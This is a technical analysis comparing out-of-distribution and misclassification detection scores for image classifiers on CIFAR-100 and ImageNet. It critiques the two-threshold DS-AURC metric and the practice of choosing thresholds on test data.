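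Both measures also depend on how many OOD images are in the test. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, MSP has nearly the same AUROC on near-OOD images (80.82%) as on far-OOD images (79.31%), but its AURC is 202.59 for near-OOD and 368.07 for far-OOD. A likely reason is that some far-OOD sets are very large, such as MNIST, which has 70,000 images compared with about 10,000 in the CIFAR-100 test set. AURC is therefore useful for comparing scores on the same test, but not for comparing near-OOD with far-OOD results.

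### Each score on its own

The table shows AURC for near-OOD followed by far-OOD, using the OpenOOD test sets. Lower is better.

| Score | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.59 / 368.07 | 241.44 / 98.15 |
| Energy | 205.79 / 345.83 | 355.94 / 214.35 |
| GradNorm | 322.48 / 518.60 | 532.10 / 454.47 |
| ViM | 270.50 / 359.40 | 299.90 / 139.83 |
| SIRC (MSP, feature norm) | 199.20 / 354.96 | 244.86 / 102.46 |
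| SIRC (MSP, residual) | 198.86 / 354.72 | 245.16 / 102.87 |
| SIRC (entropy, feature norm) | 198.46 / 349.53 | 264.08 / 118.81 |
| SIRC (entropy, residual) | 198.66 / 349.68 | 267.67 / 118.81 |

The text of *From Misclassifications to Outliers* gives the ImageNet network as DINOv3 ViT-L/16, but the project page lists DeiT-B for the comparison of scores and DINOv3 for separate experiments on training. The main table's accuracy of 81.79% also fits DeiT-B, for which Wang and colleagues reported 81.98%.

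All four versions of SIRC beat MSP on CIFAR-100, by about four points on near-OOD data and 13 to 19 on far-OOD data. This agrees with Xia and Bouganis, who found in 2022 that SIRC matches or beats MSP on convolutional networks. But all four versions do worse than MSP on DeiT-B, a vision transformer.

ViM does slightly better than MSP on far-OOD images with CIFAR-100 and worse in the other three comparisons. It had a higher average AUROC than MSP when Wang and colleagues tested both on DeiT, but they did not count the classifier's mistakes.

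GradNorm does worse on DeiT-B than a random ranking would. OpenOOD has 45,000 ID test images for ImageNet, of which DeiT-B classifies about 36,800 correctly. If a random score accepted images from those 45,000 and the 49,000 in SSB-hard, about 61% of the accepted images would be errors at any coverage. With NINCO instead of SSB-hard, 28% would be errors. Averaging the two gives a near-OOD AURC of about 442, compared with GradNorm's 532. This is consistent with GradNorm's below-chance AUROC on other vision transformers.

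### Why SIRC loses to MSP on DeiT-B

Most of SIRC's largest losses come from using entropy as the softmax score. Replacing MSP with entropy raises its AURC (lower is better) by 19 to 23 points on near-OOD data and about 16 on far-OOD data, while replacing the feature norm with the residual raises it by less than four.

Entropy depends on how the network distributes probability among the classes it did not predict. If the top class has 90% and one other class has the remaining 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If the remaining 10% is spread evenly over 999 classes, the entropy is 1.02, although MSP is 0.9 in both cases. DeiT's training recipe includes label smoothing, MixUp and CutMix, which teach the network to give some probability to other classes. How the network distributes that probability may therefore be a poor indicator of whether its prediction is correct.

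The versions of SIRC that use MSP still lose three to five points. The residual may explain part of this loss. Its poor FPR95 on DeiT suggested that some ID images have unusually long residuals. If so, SIRC would penalise those images and make little use of the range where the residual works well, because it reacts strongly only to extreme values.

However, the black-box estimator of Narasimhan and colleagues, which subtracts 1/S₂ from MSP, loses almost the same amount. Its AURC on DeiT-B is 244.49 / 101.96 with the feature norm and 245.49 / 102.55 with the residual. If the norm is large, subtracting its inverse should hardly change the ranking, and on CIFAR-100 the result is almost identical to MSP's. The similar losses on DeiT-B may therefore come from something other than the feature scores, such as a small difference in how the code computed the softmax.

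SIRC loses to MSP on some transformers but not all. Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2026), in *GPify*, trained several networks on 100 ImageNet classes and used 50 other ImageNet classes as OOD. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating correct predictions from mistakes, and then from OOD images.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.27 / 80.76 | 90.90 / 86.96 |
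| Feature norm | 81.49 / 81.23 | 80.61 / 80.94 |
| Residual | 86.03 / 85.38 | 86.95 / 86.78 |
| SIRC (MSP, residual) | 83.87 / 81.52 | 91.26 / 87.73 |
| ViM | 86.58 / 85.65 | 88.26 / 87.76 |

SIRC beats MSP by less than a point on both networks. On ViT-B/16, the residual alone is 4.6 points better than MSP at detecting OOD images, but SIRC gains only 0.8 points from it. This supports the idea that SIRC leaves most of a good feature score unused. The residual also detects mistakes well here, although SIRC's design assumes it can't.

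The score that Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues propose, also called GPify, responds to the feature score over its whole range. They fit a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how common a feature vector is, and compute the share q of ID images with less common features. With C classes, the score is

GPify = (MSP − 1/C) · q + 1/C

An ID image with typical features has a q of about 0.5, which halves the amount by which its confidence exceeds 1/C, whereas SIRC would hardly change the image's score. The version of GPify that computes q from the flow's training images reaches 87.08 / 86.35 on ViT-B/16, well above SIRC. On Swin-B, its AUROC for mistakes is 88.10%, almost three points below MSP's. Giving the feature score more influence helps when that score is good at finding mistakes and hurts when it is worse at this than MSP.

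### What a second threshold recovers

The next table gives DS-AURC with one threshold on MSP, the confidence score, and the other on each of various OOD scores. The DINOv3 network is the one from the training experiments with ordinary fine-tuning. ReAct is the energy score computed after capping unusually large features.

| OOD score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | DeiT-B, ImageNet | DINOv3, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
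| MSP (same score twice) | 202.38 / 367.56 | 241.35 / 98.13 | 168.33 / 48.07 |
| GradNorm | 201.08 / 365.74 | 240.78 / 97.78 | – |
| ViM | 198.39 / 321.09 | 231.73 / 81.86 | 153.82 / 41.95 |
| Mahalanobis | 201.78 / 355.07 | 226.20 / 77.30 | 154.64 / 40.43 |
| ReAct | 199.61 / 331.40 | 239.29 / 93.36 | 146.42 / 39.29 |

On DeiT-B, ViM alone is much worse than MSP, but adding it to MSP as a second threshold improves on MSP alone. The ViM threshold can remove OOD images while MSP ranks the remaining predictions, so ViM does not have to detect mistakes. Compared with MSP alone, the pair lowers AURC by 17% on far-OOD images but only 4% on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the reductions are 13% and 2%.

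Yang Li and co-authors conclude that OOD scores help only marginally on near-OOD images. Their DINOv3 results are more encouraging, with near-OOD reductions of 9% for ViM and 13% for ReAct.

The gains on DeiT-B almost disappear in the other measure, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted images that are ID and correctly classified, and recall is the share of all ID images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Adding ViM to MSP leaves DS-F1 at 70.55% on near-OOD and raises it from 79.05% to 79.18% on far-OOD. ViM therefore lowers the risk at some coverages with little or no improvement in the best balance between precision and recall.

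Changing the training can help more than adding an OOD score. The paper's training recipe, SURE+, adds heavily altered and blended images and averages the network's weights over time. On CIFAR-100, it lowers near-OOD DS-AURC with MSP alone from 202.38 to 173.45, while adding the best OOD score to the ordinary network lowers it only to 196.46. Part of SURE+'s improvement comes from accuracy rising from 77.32% to 81.66%, which leaves fewer mistakes to reject. On DINOv3, SURE+ with MSP alone scores 156.00 on near-OOD, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning with ViM as a second threshold.

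### Choosing thresholds on the test data

DS-AURC cannot be worse than the AURC of either score alone, because it uses the best pair of thresholds, and setting one threshold low enough to accept everything leaves a single-score rule. The definition therefore guarantees the finding that two scores consistently beat one, and only the size of the gain is evidence for an OOD score.

GradNorm ranks images worse than chance on DeiT-B, but adding it to MSP still lowers AURC from 241.44 to 240.78. Energy and one version of SIRC give exactly the same DS-AURC as GradNorm, 240.78 / 97.78. Three such different scores are unlikely to add the same information, so a gain this small probably comes from the calculation itself. ViM's gain of almost ten points on near-OOD images is much larger.

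An additional experiment in the paper gives results that contradict the definition of DS-AURC. On CIFAR-100, DS-AURC is 198.39 / 321.09 with ViM as the OOD score and MSP as the confidence score, but 673.00 / 684.09 with the roles swapped. The two results should be the same, because an image must pass both thresholds in either case. The second result is also far worse than MSP alone, which should be impossible.

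Yang Li and co-authors take this as a sign that ViM is a poor confidence score. ViM's single-score results support that view, but the swapped result more likely comes from an error in how the code chose the thresholds. When ReAct is the confidence score, the DS-AURC is close to the AURC of the OOD score alone, as if the ReAct threshold had no effect. The main results all use MSP as the confidence score, so this problem need not affect them.

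In deployment, the user has to choose the thresholds before seeing the OOD images. The paper tests this once, on CIFAR-100, using MSP and ReAct rather than ViM. It selects the thresholds that give the best F1 on validation images, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and applies them to a test with MNIST as the OOD data.

| Thresholds | MSP only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on validation data | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
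| Chosen on test data | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

The pair chosen on validation data still beats either single score with a threshold chosen the same way, so some of the advantage carries over to a different kind of OOD image. But its F1 of 26.0% is well below the 31.9% of the best pair on the test data, and even below MSP alone with its best test threshold. The best MSP threshold fell from 0.927 on the validation data to 0.371 on the test data, so the validation thresholds were much too strict on confidence. DS-F1 and DS-AURC don't capture this loss because they always use the thresholds that work best on the test data.
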